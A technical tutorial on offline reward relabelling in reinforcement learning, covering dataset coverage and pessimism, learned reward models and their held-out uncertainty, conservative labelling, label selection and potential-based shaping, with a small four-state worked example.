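# Evaluating offline reward relabelling: held-out uncertainty, potential-based form, terminal outcomes and dataset coverage

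## What offline reward relabelling is and what has to be checked

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good rule for making a series of decisions, using rewards, which are numbers that grade each step. Usually, a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its rule. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the rule on a fixed dataset of past behaviour, for cases where new interaction would be expensive or dangerous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital, which cannot run new experiments on past patients and has to learn from the records it already holds.

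Offline reward relabelling replaces the reward of each step in a logged dataset, or fills in rewards that nobody recorded, before training. It leaves the states and actions unchanged. Relabelling is often hard to avoid, because the log may come from another task or hold only a final result for each patient or robot run. The trained policy then depends on the new rewards, so someone has to check whether it still performs the intended task.

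### The decision problem and the log

The standard model here is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state, a reward r for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

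r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The value J(π) of a policy π is its expected return.

A log is a set of transitions (s, a, r, s′) produced by another policy, such as that of clinicians, human drivers or an earlier controller. Relabelling keeps s, a and s′ and replaces r with a relabelled reward r̃. The original criterion is whatever defines success on the task. It is often the old reward, but it may be an outcome, such as recovery or death, that no per-step number in the log captures.

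### Coverage and pessimism

A dataset's coverage is which states, actions and transitions it contains, and how often. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show why coverage matters with a bandit, a problem with one state and several actions ("arms") that each give a reward. The best arm always gives 1/2. Every other arm gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dataset contains many pulls of the best arm and one pull of a bad arm, which happened to give 1. The bad arm then has an average of 1 in the dataset, so a learner that picks the highest average picks it. More data of the same kind need not help. They prove that for any dataset of 500 samples or more, there is a bandit on which this rule falls short of the best arm by nearly 0.3 on average, even though the best arm accounts for more than nine pulls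 in ten.

Pessimism corrects this by assigning low value to whatever the data support poorly. In the bandit, the learner subtracts from each arm's average a penalty of √(log(2|A|/δ) / 2N(a)), where N(a) is the number of pulls of that arm, |A| is the number of arms and δ is a small allowed chance of error. With two arms, δ = 0.1, 200 pulls of the good arm and one of the bad, the penalties are about 0.10 and 1.36. The good arm then scores about 0.40, while the bad arm, despite its lucky pull, scores about −0.36.

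The same idea applies to problems with many steps, but these need additional techniques, such as penalties on rare state–action pairs, terms that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, and deliberately low value estimates. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this conservatism as the field's dominant design principle. Conservatism pushes training towards in-support policies, which take only actions the dataset contains in the states they reach.

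How well a pessimistic learner can do depends on a ratio of visit frequencies. Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted share of steps on which policy π takes action a in state s:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a under π)

Let μ(s, a) be the share of that pair in the data. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

C^π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

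Its value for an optimal policy is called C\*. A log that follows the optimal policy exactly has C\* = 1. If C\* = 10, the optimal policy visits some state–action pair ten times as often as it appears in the data. If the optimal policy needs an action that the log lacks, C\* is infinite. In the bandit case, the pessimistic rule's expected loss with N samples is at most of order √(C\*/N), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so achieving the same bound with C\* = 10 requires about ten times as much data as with C\* = 1.

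Without pessimism, the standard guarantees require a bounded ratio for every policy the learner might consider, and that bound can be too large to be useful. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a tree of decisions H steps deep in which each path is a separate policy and the largest ratio is at least |A|^H whatever the data. A pessimistic learner needs the data to cover only the policy it has to match. If the data don't cover the best policy, the learner can still compete with the best policy they do cover.

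"Optimal" means optimal for the reward in the dataset. Relabelling changes that reward, so a different policy may become optimal, with a different C\*, even though the logged states and actions stay the same.

### Where the new rewards come from

In the simplest case, a known formula gives the reward for a new task from logged data, so one log can serve many tasks. Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collected data in simulation using exploration rewards, which were high where a learned model predicted badly. They then replaced those rewards with task rewards computed from the recorded observations and trained offline.

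Usually no formula for the reward exists, so people fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts rewards for transitions without a trusted label. If part of the log has trusted rewards, the model learns from that part and labels the rest. Trusted labels cost money, so it matters which transitions get them. SURE, the selection rule in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), chooses which transitions to label using both the reward model's uncertainty and the reachability of states that currently look valuable.

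Many logs record only one result per trajectory, such as whether the patient recovered or the proof passed. One can still fit per-step rewards by minimising the squared difference between the recorded result and the sum of predicted rewards along the trajectory. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, even with good coverage, any algorithm may need on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories of length H to come within ε of the best policy. The error bound has an extra factor of H compared with a log that has a reward at every step. These results assume that the recorded result is a sum of per-step rewards. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories.

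Preferences are another source. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, cut short segments out of the log, ask a person which of two is better, and fit the reward model to the answers. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring segment j to segment i is

exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

with R the sum of predicted rewards over a segment. The segments already exist, so nobody has to run a robot or build a simulator to get them. The formula does leave something open, though. A constant added to every step cancels out when the two segments are equally long, and in a task where trajectories differ in length that constant can change which policy is best.

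Some datasets have no rewards or comparisons, only a few expert demonstrations and many unlabelled episodes of mixed quality. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) introduced ORIL (Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning) for this case in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. ORIL trains a classifier to tell expert states from unlabelled ones, uses its output (between 0 and 1) as the reward throughout the data, and then runs an ordinary offline learner. Some of the unlabelled episodes succeed, but a classifier that fits its training data perfectly gives even their good states a reward of 0. To counter this, they used a reweighted loss that does not assume that unlabelled states are bad. They also trained the classifier on only half of the unlabelled episodes while labelling all of them, to keep it from memorising the set it would label.

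On four simulated tasks with a robot arm, ORIL reached returns between 214 and 305. Behaviour cloning, which imitates logged actions, got between 103 and 210, and the same offline learner with the true rewards got between 300 and 325. A more informative baseline is flat labels, which assign 1 to every expert state and 0 to every other, without a classifier. On the insertion task, flat labels scored 100 against ORIL's 260. On the box task they scored 302 against 305, so the learned reward added almost nothing there, which ORIL's score alone would not have shown. There seem to be no published repetitions of these comparisons with newer learners. The closest later work is *From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025), which also labels a static dataset from expert demonstrations, but uses the prediction error between two networks instead of a classifier. It reports results competitive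 with reward-labelled training on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks.

Two options need no reward model. The first is to assign zero reward to every unlabelled transition, as *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) does. The second is to keep the old reward and add a shaping term, such as a bonus for progress. Potential-based terms, which add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, are preferable because they are designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

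More recently, the labels have come from large models that take in images and text. The method in *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives such a model a sequence of camera images, the logged actions and the task instruction. It first prompts the model to analyse what changed between the images, then to score each action from 0 to 10. Newer reward models for robots are trained directly on robot data, and many estimate how far the task has progressed. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, point out that such a progress score may stay high after a wrong move, because an object pushed the wrong way near the target can look much like a late stage of success. Their model learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change next, and scores the actual change by its direction and size.

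### Why a high relabelled return proves little

A policy trained on relabelled rewards has to be judged by the original criterion. A high return in relabelled rewards is not enough, because the policy was trained to achieve it and could do so even if the labels were nonsense. With a simulator, it is easy enough to run the policy and score it, as Żołna and colleagues could. But much of the case for offline learning rests on tasks without a simulator. Jiang and Xie note that in clinical trials, recommendation and online education, patients, users and students are part of the environment, and people are hard to simulate accurately.

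The remaining option is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. It is much harder than testing a classifier on held-out examples. The basic estimator weights each logged trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected it. This weight is a product with one factor per step, so if a factor can reach C, the number of trajectories needed can grow like C^H over H steps. Estimators built on value functions avoid this exponential growth but require stronger assumptions about the functions they fit. All of these estimators use the logged rewards, so if the log has only relabelled rewards, they still estimate the relabelled return.

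Offline reward relabelling can go wrong in the labels or in how the learner responds to them. A label can be false, or labels can look sensible on each transition and still let a bad policy collect more reward than a good one.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the relabelled return *subject to* staying within the data. If nearly every policy that stays within the data is good, this constraint is mostly enough to produce a good policy, whatever the labels. On many benchmark datasets, they trained well-performing policies with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true ones. A good policy is therefore weak evidence for good labels. Conversely, if the data are biased against the user's intention, even the correct reward may fail to produce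 the right behaviour. The analysis behind SURE similarly divides the performance gap into a fixed term that comes from the offline data and a term that depends on the labels, and better labels shrink only the second.

### A running example

A problem with four states is small enough to work through by hand. The states are S (start), M (midway), G (goal) and X (failure), and a trajectory ends when it reaches G or X. Each action has a fixed outcome. At S, "go" leads to M and "quit" leads to X. At M, "finish" leads to G and "back" leads to S.

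The original reward is 1 on entering G and 0 otherwise, and the original criterion is the return under this reward with γ = 0.9. The best policy goes and then finishes, so its reward arrives on the second step and its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The naive relabelling adds 0.5 on each entry into M, the sort of bonus someone might add to encourage progress.

The first logged dataset, D1, contains 60 trajectories "go, finish" and 40 trajectories "quit". The second, D2, contains all of D1 plus 20 trajectories "go, back, go, finish". The action "back" therefore occurs 20 times in D2 and never in D1.

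| Transition | Original reward | Naive relabelled reward | Count in D1 | Count in D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, go → M | 0 | 0.5 | 60 | 100 |
| S, quit → X | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| M, finish → G | 1 | 1 | 60 | 80 |
| M, back → S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All transitions | | | 160 | 240 |

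## Reward-model uncertainty on held-out trajectories

When a reward model fills in the labels, the first check is how far to trust its predictions. This requires comparing its uncertainty estimates with its actual errors on held-out trajectories, which are whole trajectories with trusted rewards that were excluded from its training data.

### How to split the data

Logged behaviour is better split by whole trajectory than by individual transition when testing a learned reward model. A robot arm, for example, barely moves between one frame and the next. If a random fifth of the transitions is held out, nearly every one has a near-copy in the training set, and a model that had only memorised its training data would do well. Keeping each trajectory whole, on one side of the split or the other, removes this leak. Related trajectories, such as three admissions of the same patient, belong on the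 same side for the same reason.

With preference data, held-out trajectories must be set aside before the log is cut into segments and the segments are paired. Otherwise the same segment can appear in both a training comparison and a test comparison. Some logs have no separate trajectories to hold out. Shin and colleagues point out that the dataset for Maze2D, a benchmark in which an agent moves a ball through a maze, is one continuous trajectory between random goals. The best substitute is probably to cut that trajectory into long blocks and discard a stretch between the training and test blocks.

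Splitting by trajectory is not enough when trajectories resemble each other. D1 in the running example has 100 trajectories but only two distinct ones, so almost any test set repeats trajectories from the training set. D2 adds 20 trajectories that contain "back", and training on D1 and testing on those 20 is more informative. This splits the data by source, which might be a hospital, a robot, a human operator or an earlier policy. With several sources, the evaluator trains on all but one, tests on the source left out, and repeats this for each source.

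Testing a reward model only on held-out data from its training source can miss serious failures on other data, as an experiment in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows. They trained reward models on 50,000 labelled transitions from an expert policy for a simulated walking robot, used the models to label 100,000 transitions from a random policy, and trained an offline learner on both sets. The prediction error became small within three passes through the labelled data. Yet across four network sizes, the resulting policies scored between 1.2 and 13.3, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. When the random data was labelled and the expert data was not, the scores were between 95 and 99. Hu and colleagues suspect that the failure came from the shift between the two sources, which a test set drawn from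 the expert data could not have revealed.

### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of reward models that start from different random weights and train on the same labels. Each member predicts a reward for a transition. The mean prediction becomes the transition's reward label, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. Members agree where the training labels determine the reward function and tend to disagree elsewhere. Shin and colleagues found that different random seeds produced enough variety, and Hu and colleagues used ten members. When the training labels are preferences, the members vote on which of two segments is better. If a fraction p of them vote for one segment, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p). For ten members, that is 0.25 when they split evenly, 0.09 when nine agree and 0 when all do.

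Dropout obtains a similar spread from a single network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training update. Usually all units are active during prediction, but here the random switching stays on, and the spread is the standard deviation of the outputs when the same input is run through the network many times. This takes less compute than training ten networks. However, many implementations draw a new random subset for every input, which gives the steps of a trajectory unrelated errors. To estimate uncertainty about a whole trajectory, the same units should stay off for all of its steps within each pass.

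If the reward is linear in known features, a formula gives the uncertainty directly. Let φ(s, a) be a vector of d numbers that describes a state–action pair, and suppose that the reward is φ(s, a)ᵀθ for some unknown vector θ. Ridge regression picks the θ that minimises the squared error on the labelled pairs plus λ‖θ‖², a penalty that keeps the weights small. One then forms the matrix

Λ = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀ

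with the sum running over the labelled pairs. The width at any pair is

σ(s, a) = √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a))

The width is large for pairs whose features rarely appear in the labelled data. With one-hot features, each state–action pair has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Λ is diagonal, with the entry λ + n for a pair with n labels. With λ = 1, the width is 1/√(1 + n), so it is 1 for an unlabelled pair and 0.1 after 99 labels. If every transition in D1 has a trusted label, the width is 0.128 for "go" and for "finish" (60 labels each), 0.156 for "quit" (40 labels) and 1 for "back" (none).

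Multiplying the width by a factor α turns it into an error bar. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, which introduced the label-selection rule SURE, uses

α = √λ · S + η √(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + n/λ))

Here S is an upper limit on the length of the true θ, η is the noise level of the labels, and n is the total number of labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward is within ασ of the prediction for every pair at once. In the running example, the labels have no noise and θ has length 1, so α = 1. Ridge regression on D1 predicts 60/61 ≈ 0.984 for "finish". The true reward is 1, so the error is 0.016, well inside the error bar of 0.128.

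The formula for σ depends only on which pairs have labels, not on the rewards, so σ cannot show that the labels are wrong. If the labels include the naive bonus of 0.5 on entering M, the model learns to predict about 0.49 for "go", with the same width of 0.128. The members of an ensemble trained on those labels would also agree on the bonus. The held-out trajectories can test the labels only if their rewards come from the original criterion.

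### From steps to returns

The original criterion usually scores a whole trajectory, so the error that matters is the error of a sum. Suppose a reward model has a typical error of 0.05 at each of 100 steps. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the undiscounted sum is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. If they are fully correlated, perhaps because the model overrates everything filmed in bright light, it is 0.05 × 100 = 5. With a correlation of ρ between any two steps, it is

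0.05 × √(100 × (1 + 99ρ))

and a correlation of only 0.1 already gives 1.65. Discounting narrows the range but does not remove it. With γ = 0.99, independent errors give 0.33 and fully correlated ones 3.2.

Per-step error bars omit this correlation. An uncertainty estimate includes it if each ensemble member scores the whole trajectory using its own rewards and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of those returns. For example, two members might score the trajectory "go, finish" with γ = 0.9. If one predicts rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 for the two steps and the other predicts −0.1 and 1.1, their returns are 0.91 and 0.89. If instead one predicts 0.1 and 1.1 and the other predicts −0.1 and 0.9, their returns are 1.09 and 0.71. The members disagree by the same amount at each step in both cases, but their returns differ by 19 times as much in the second.

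Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define reward uncertainty directly on trajectories. They keep all reward functions that fit the preference data nearly as well as the best one does. The uncertainty of a trajectory τ is then the largest gap between the returns that any two of those functions assign to it:

u(τ) = max |R₁(τ) − R₂(τ)|

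Two reward functions can disagree about how good two trajectories are and still agree about which is better, so a large value does not always mean that the choice is uncertain. For pairs, Pace and colleagues therefore use the largest gap between reward functions in the predicted probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other.

### Measuring the errors

If the held-out labels are preferences, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks as the person did. It ignores the model's confidence, which log loss takes into account. Log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. Predicting 0.5 every time gives 0.69. A model that ranks nine pairs in ten correctly has a log loss of 0.33 if it always gives its choice a probability of 90%. If it always gives 99%, its log loss is 0.47, which is worse,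 although the accuracy is the same.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the pairs it gives a probability of about 0.8 should turn out as predicted. One checks this by grouping the held-out pairs by predicted probability and counting how many in each group turned out as predicted.

For held-out trajectories with trusted rewards, one can count how many true returns fall inside the model's 90% intervals. If the spread is roughly normal, each interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the mean. Of 40 held-out trajectories, about 36 should fall inside, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a count of 32 would be a bad sign but 35 would not. Steps from the same trajectory share errors, so testing all 4,000 steps in 40 trajectories of 100 steps gives an effective sample size much closer to 40. The evaluation should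 also report the average interval width, because intervals can contain the true returns simply by being very wide.

Ensemble disagreement should also predict where the errors are. A simple test is to sort the held-out trajectories by disagreement and compare the actual errors in the top and bottom quarters. This test matters more than the interval count, because intervals that are too narrow can all be widened by a constant factor until they contain 90% of the returns, but rescaling cannot fix an uncertainty estimate that is high in the wrong places. Both tests are worth repeating for each data source, since a good average can hide poor results on one source.

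### Writing uncertainty into the labels

Hu and colleagues use the error bar to change the labels. Their method, Provable Data Sharing, gives each unlabelled transition the conservative label

r̃(s, a) = max(r̂(s, a) − ασ(s, a), 0)

where r̂ is the ridge prediction. As long as the error bar holds, this label never exceeds the true reward, and it falls short by at most 2ασ. In D1, "finish" would get 0.984 − 0.128 = 0.856 and every other pair would get 0.

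For neural networks, they take the lowest of ten ensemble predictions, subtract k standard deviations and again replace negative results with 0. The penalty weight k depends on how the two parts of the data compare:

k = 25 × max(μ − μ̂, 0) / |μ|

Here μ is the mean predicted reward on the labelled data and μ̂ is the mean on the unlabelled data. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If μ̂ is 10% lower than μ, k is 2.5, and if the two are equal, k is 0. A very large k sets every uncertain label to zero, which is close to the zero-labelling rule of Yu and colleagues.

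The penalty helped most where the labelled and unlabelled data differed most. In one set of AntMaze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot walks to a goal in a maze, Hu and colleagues divided the data among three goals in two ways. When they assigned each trajectory to the nearest goal, so that the labelled data for one goal differed from the rest, conservative labels scored 53.2 and plain predictions scored 20.2. When they assigned trajectories at random, the scores were 42.5 and 42.2.

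The walking-robot result is harder to interpret. With expert labels and random unlabelled data, the main results report scores of 39.5 for conservative labels, 25.7 for zero labels and 2.7 for plain predictions. The appendix reports 77.6 for conservative labels on the same task, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Training on the true rewards scored only 22.6, so here too a policy's score is a poor guide to the accuracy of the labels it was trained on.

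The method has two weaknesses. First, the rule for k depends on the predictions it is meant to guard against, so a model that overestimates rewards in the unlabelled data receives the smallest penalty. Second, 0 is a cautious label only because Hu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If the reward for a crash is −1, a label of 0 on an unrecognised crash is too high. Such a task should use the lowest possible reward instead of 0.

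### From label uncertainty to policy loss

The analysis behind SURE connects label uncertainty to the trained policy. It assumes that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. Write J for the return under the true rewards, J̃ for the return under conservative labels, π\* for the best policy under the true rewards and π̂ for the trained policy. Adding and subtracting two terms gives

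J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − J̃(π\*)] + [J̃(π\*) − J̃(π̂)] + [J̃(π̂) − J(π̂)]

Each bracket has its own bound:

- J̃(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most 0, because conservative labels never exceed the true rewards.
- J̃(π\*) − J̃(π̂) is the offline learner's loss on the labels in its dataset. The guarantee for a pessimistic learner limits it to some amount Γ.
- J(π\*) − J̃(π\*) adds up how far the labels fall short along the best policy's path. The shortfall is at most 2ασ at each step.

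The discounted sum of these shortfalls equals 1/(1 − γ) times their average over the best policy's visits. An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ Γ + (2α / (1 − γ)) × √(E[σ(s, a)²])

where the expectation is over the state–action pairs that π\* visits.

Conservative labels tighten the bound by controlling J̃(π̂) − J(π̂). With plain predictions, this difference is positive whenever the model overestimates the trained policy's reward, and training favours behaviour whose reward is overestimated. Conservative labels leave only uncertainty along the best policy's path in the bound.

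Γ is supposed to depend only on the transition data, so the choice of labels should not change it. This holds if the best policy for the conservative labels stays on pairs that the data cover. The proof's argument for this condition is that pessimism keeps the *learned* policy within the data, but that does not show that the best policy stays there too.

The bound can also be very loose. With all of D1 labelled, the label term is 1.12, which is more than the highest possible return of 0.9. Adding up the shortfalls step by step, without the root mean square, gives 0.49. The actual loss is zero if the learner finds the best policy for the conservative labels, because that policy is still "go, finish". The bound is more useful for deciding where labels would help than for predicting the loss.

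Hu and colleagues proved an earlier bound with a similar structure, in which one term shrinks as either kind of data grows and the other shrinks only with more labelled data. More unlabelled trajectories help the learner predict how the environment behaves, but not which outcomes are good.

### Which transitions to label

The bound implies that new labels should go to transitions that the best policy visits and the reward model is uncertain about. Those visits are unknown in advance, so SURE estimates them from the policy it has trained so far. It scores each unlabelled transition by multiplying σ²/(1 + σ²) by a measure of how readily the transition leads to the ones that currently look most valuable. After each batch of 64 labels, it refits the reward model and the policy. Part of the score, with a weight of 0.1, follows the distribution of the logged data, so that early mistakes about value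 don't rule out whole regions.

The experiments started from logs without rewards and measured how many states needed labels before the policy reached 95% of the return achieved with full labelling. Each figure is an average over 50 runs.

| Share of states labelled | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Reachability alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Medium | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
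| Maze2D-Large | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing the most uncertain transitions was barely better than choosing at random. Much of the uncertainty was in places that no good policy visits, so the average uncertainty over a log is a poor measure of how safe the labels are. The uncertainty along promising trajectories is a better measure.

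In an artificial problem with 48 states that satisfies the linear assumptions exactly, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95%, against 132 for random choice. With two other offline learners, SURE reached 90% of the full-label return with 4.4 to 13.7 times fewer labels than random choice. However, SURE needs more computing time, about 20 times as much as random choice on Maze2D-Large. All the labels were the benchmarks' own rewards, so these experiments didn't test how human labelling errors affect SURE.

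Shin and colleagues earlier compared ensembles against dropout, using preference questions instead of reward labels. They also compared two ways of choosing a question. Disagreement picks the pair on which the predicted votes are most divided. Information gain picks the pair whose answer should reveal most about the reward function. The gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two ensemble members both predict a 50% chance that the first option is preferred, the gain is 0, because the answer can't help distinguish between their reward functions. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the gain is 0.71 bits.

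The test used tasks where training on trivial rewards had done badly. A program answered the questions by comparing true returns. On Maze2D-Medium it answered 15 questions, five on random pairs and ten on chosen pairs. The scores below are averages of three runs, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true rewards gets 100.

| Task | Ensemble, disagreement | Dropout, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, information gain | Random questions |
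|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-UMaze | 93.5 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86.4 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 44.4 | 71.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 113.7 | 84.4 | 100.6 | 91.7 | 96.1 |
| Traffic merging | 89.0 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 84.2 | 110.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 105.0 | 48.5 | 158.8 | 65.4 | 79.6 |

Ensemble disagreement performed best on three of the five tasks. Dropout disagreement beat random questions only on the smallest maze, so choosing questions with a bad uncertainty estimate can evidently be worse than choosing them at random. On traffic merging, random questions scored 110.1 and ensemble disagreement 89.0, although Shin and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement outperformed random questions on all five tasks. With three runs per figure, the smaller differences may be noise, but ensembles did better than dropout fairly consistently across the tasks.

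The theoretical case for uncertainty-based questions is not much stronger. Pace and colleagues analysed the same approach and bounded the policy's loss by a transition term and a reward term. Choosing uncertain pairs multiplies the reward term by a factor of at most 1, so the bound is no worse than for random pairs and may be no better.

### Withholding uncertain rewards

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) responds to uncertainty by withholding the reward rather than subtracting a penalty. Its model compares short clips of a robot's recent behaviour with clips from one successful demonstration, and uses the best match to estimate how far the task has progressed. A confidence gate accepts the match only if its score exceeds a threshold based on how well the demonstration's clips match one another. The robot receives a reward of 1 when accepted progress passes its previous maximum, and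 0 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. With the gate, the failed attempt earned 0.50 times as much reward as the successful one. Without it, the failed attempt earned 1.89 times as much. Four other reward models gave ratios between 0.82 and 0.97. This is a single pair of attempts, but training runs on two simulated tasks are consistent with it. Success rates fell when the researchers removed the gate or made it so strict that it blocked real progress.

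The robots in these experiments learned through new interaction. The gate could run just as well on recorded video, but the reward depends on the highest progress reached so far. Using it in a fixed dataset would require adding that progress to the state. Otherwise the same transition could have different rewards in different trajectories, and the Markov model would no longer apply.

### Low test error and a bad policy

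The main objection to all these held-out measures is that the held-out trajectories come from the logging policy, whereas the trained policy may do something else, and do it often. D2 is enough to show the problem. Suppose a reward model is exact everywhere except on "back", where it predicts 0.2 instead of 0. Only 20 of the 240 transitions are "back", so the mean absolute error is 0.017. But a policy that alternates "go" and "back" forever collects 0.2 on every second step, and its predicted return is

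0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.95

This is more than the 0.9 for going and finishing. A policy that maximises the predicted rewards would never reach G, and its return under the original reward would be 0.

The ridge width for "back" is 1/√21 ≈ 0.22 with all of D2 labelled, so subtracting it would bring the label down to 0 and remove the reason to loop. An ensemble offers this protection only if its members disagree, and networks with the same design and training data can generalise in the same wrong way. If all ten predict 0.2, their standard deviation is 0, and subtracting it leaves the label at 0.2.

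More generally, let ε be the mean absolute error of the reward model on the data. For a policy π, the error in its predicted return is at most

C^π × ε / (1 − γ)

where C^π is the concentrability coefficient of π. For the looping policy, "back" makes up 47% of the discounted steps but only 8.3% of the data, so C^π is about 5.7 and the formula gives 0.95, which is the whole of the false return. If training finds the best policy for the predicted rewards, its loss is at most this quantity for the trained policy plus the same quantity for the truly best one. A small enough test error does therefore guarantee a small loss. How small it has to be depends on a policy that does not exist yet when one tests the reward model. And for any fixed test error above zero, one can make "back" so rare in the log that the loop still wins.

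One reply is to reweight the held-out errors after a first round of training, weighting each transition by how often the trained policy visits it. On D2 this raises the mean error from 0.017 to 0.095. Weighting single transitions avoids the exploding products that come from weighting whole trajectories, but it requires estimating the new policy's visits without running it. The theory behind SURE includes a similar correction for uncertainty. It bounds the mean squared width under the best policy's visits by κ times the mean squared width under a reference distribution, where κ measures how well the reference covers the features that the best policy uses. If the reference lacks one of those features, κ is infinite. Reweighting would fail on D1 for the same reason, because D1 contains no "back" to weight.

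Splitting by source catches some of these cases. With D1 for training and the 20 backtracking trajectories for testing, "back" makes up a quarter of the test transitions, and the same mistake produces a mean error of 0.05. But neither source contains a policy that loops, and in general two sources may differ less from each other than the log does from the trained policy.

The most direct reply is to collect new labels where the trained policy goes. SURE does this in rounds, although it can label only transitions that are already in the log. Pace and colleagues learn a model of the environment from the log, simulate trajectories in it, and ask a person to compare those. They then choose the policy with the highest expected value of R̂(τ) − u_R(τ) − u_T(τ), which is the predicted return minus the uncertainties about rewards and transitions. In the running example, a person comparing the endless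 loop with "go, finish" would prefer "go, finish", and that one answer would contradict the reward model. However, the method depends on the simulated trajectories being realistic, and where the log lacks an action, the environment model's prediction of its effect is only a guess.

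## Potential-based reward changes: the guarantee and its conditions

A shaping term often comes from a formula, so it has no prediction error to measure on held-out trajectories, but it can still change which policy is best. The naive bonus in the running example does this even though every label is exactly what its designer intended. The next check is therefore whether an added reward belongs to a class of changes that provably keep the same policies optimal.

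### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified such a class. Take any bounded function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add to the reward of each transition from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal for the relabelled reward r + F is also optimal for r, and vice versa.

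The proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later state, and after T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trajectory never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. If it ends at s_T, the first term is zero provided that Φ(s_T) = 0. In both cases

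J̃(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where J̃ is the expected relabelled return. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

This preserves the order of all policies, which goes beyond the theorem's guarantee. Klassen (2016) points out in a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. This matters in practice because an offline learner rarely finds the exact optimum.

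The argument also works from any later point in a trajectory. Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. The relabelled version is

Q̃^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state lose the same Φ(s), so their ranking does not change.

With the naive bonus in the running example, taking "go" and then finishing is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Alternating "go" and "back" forever collects the bonus on every second step and is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63, so the best policy never reaches G.

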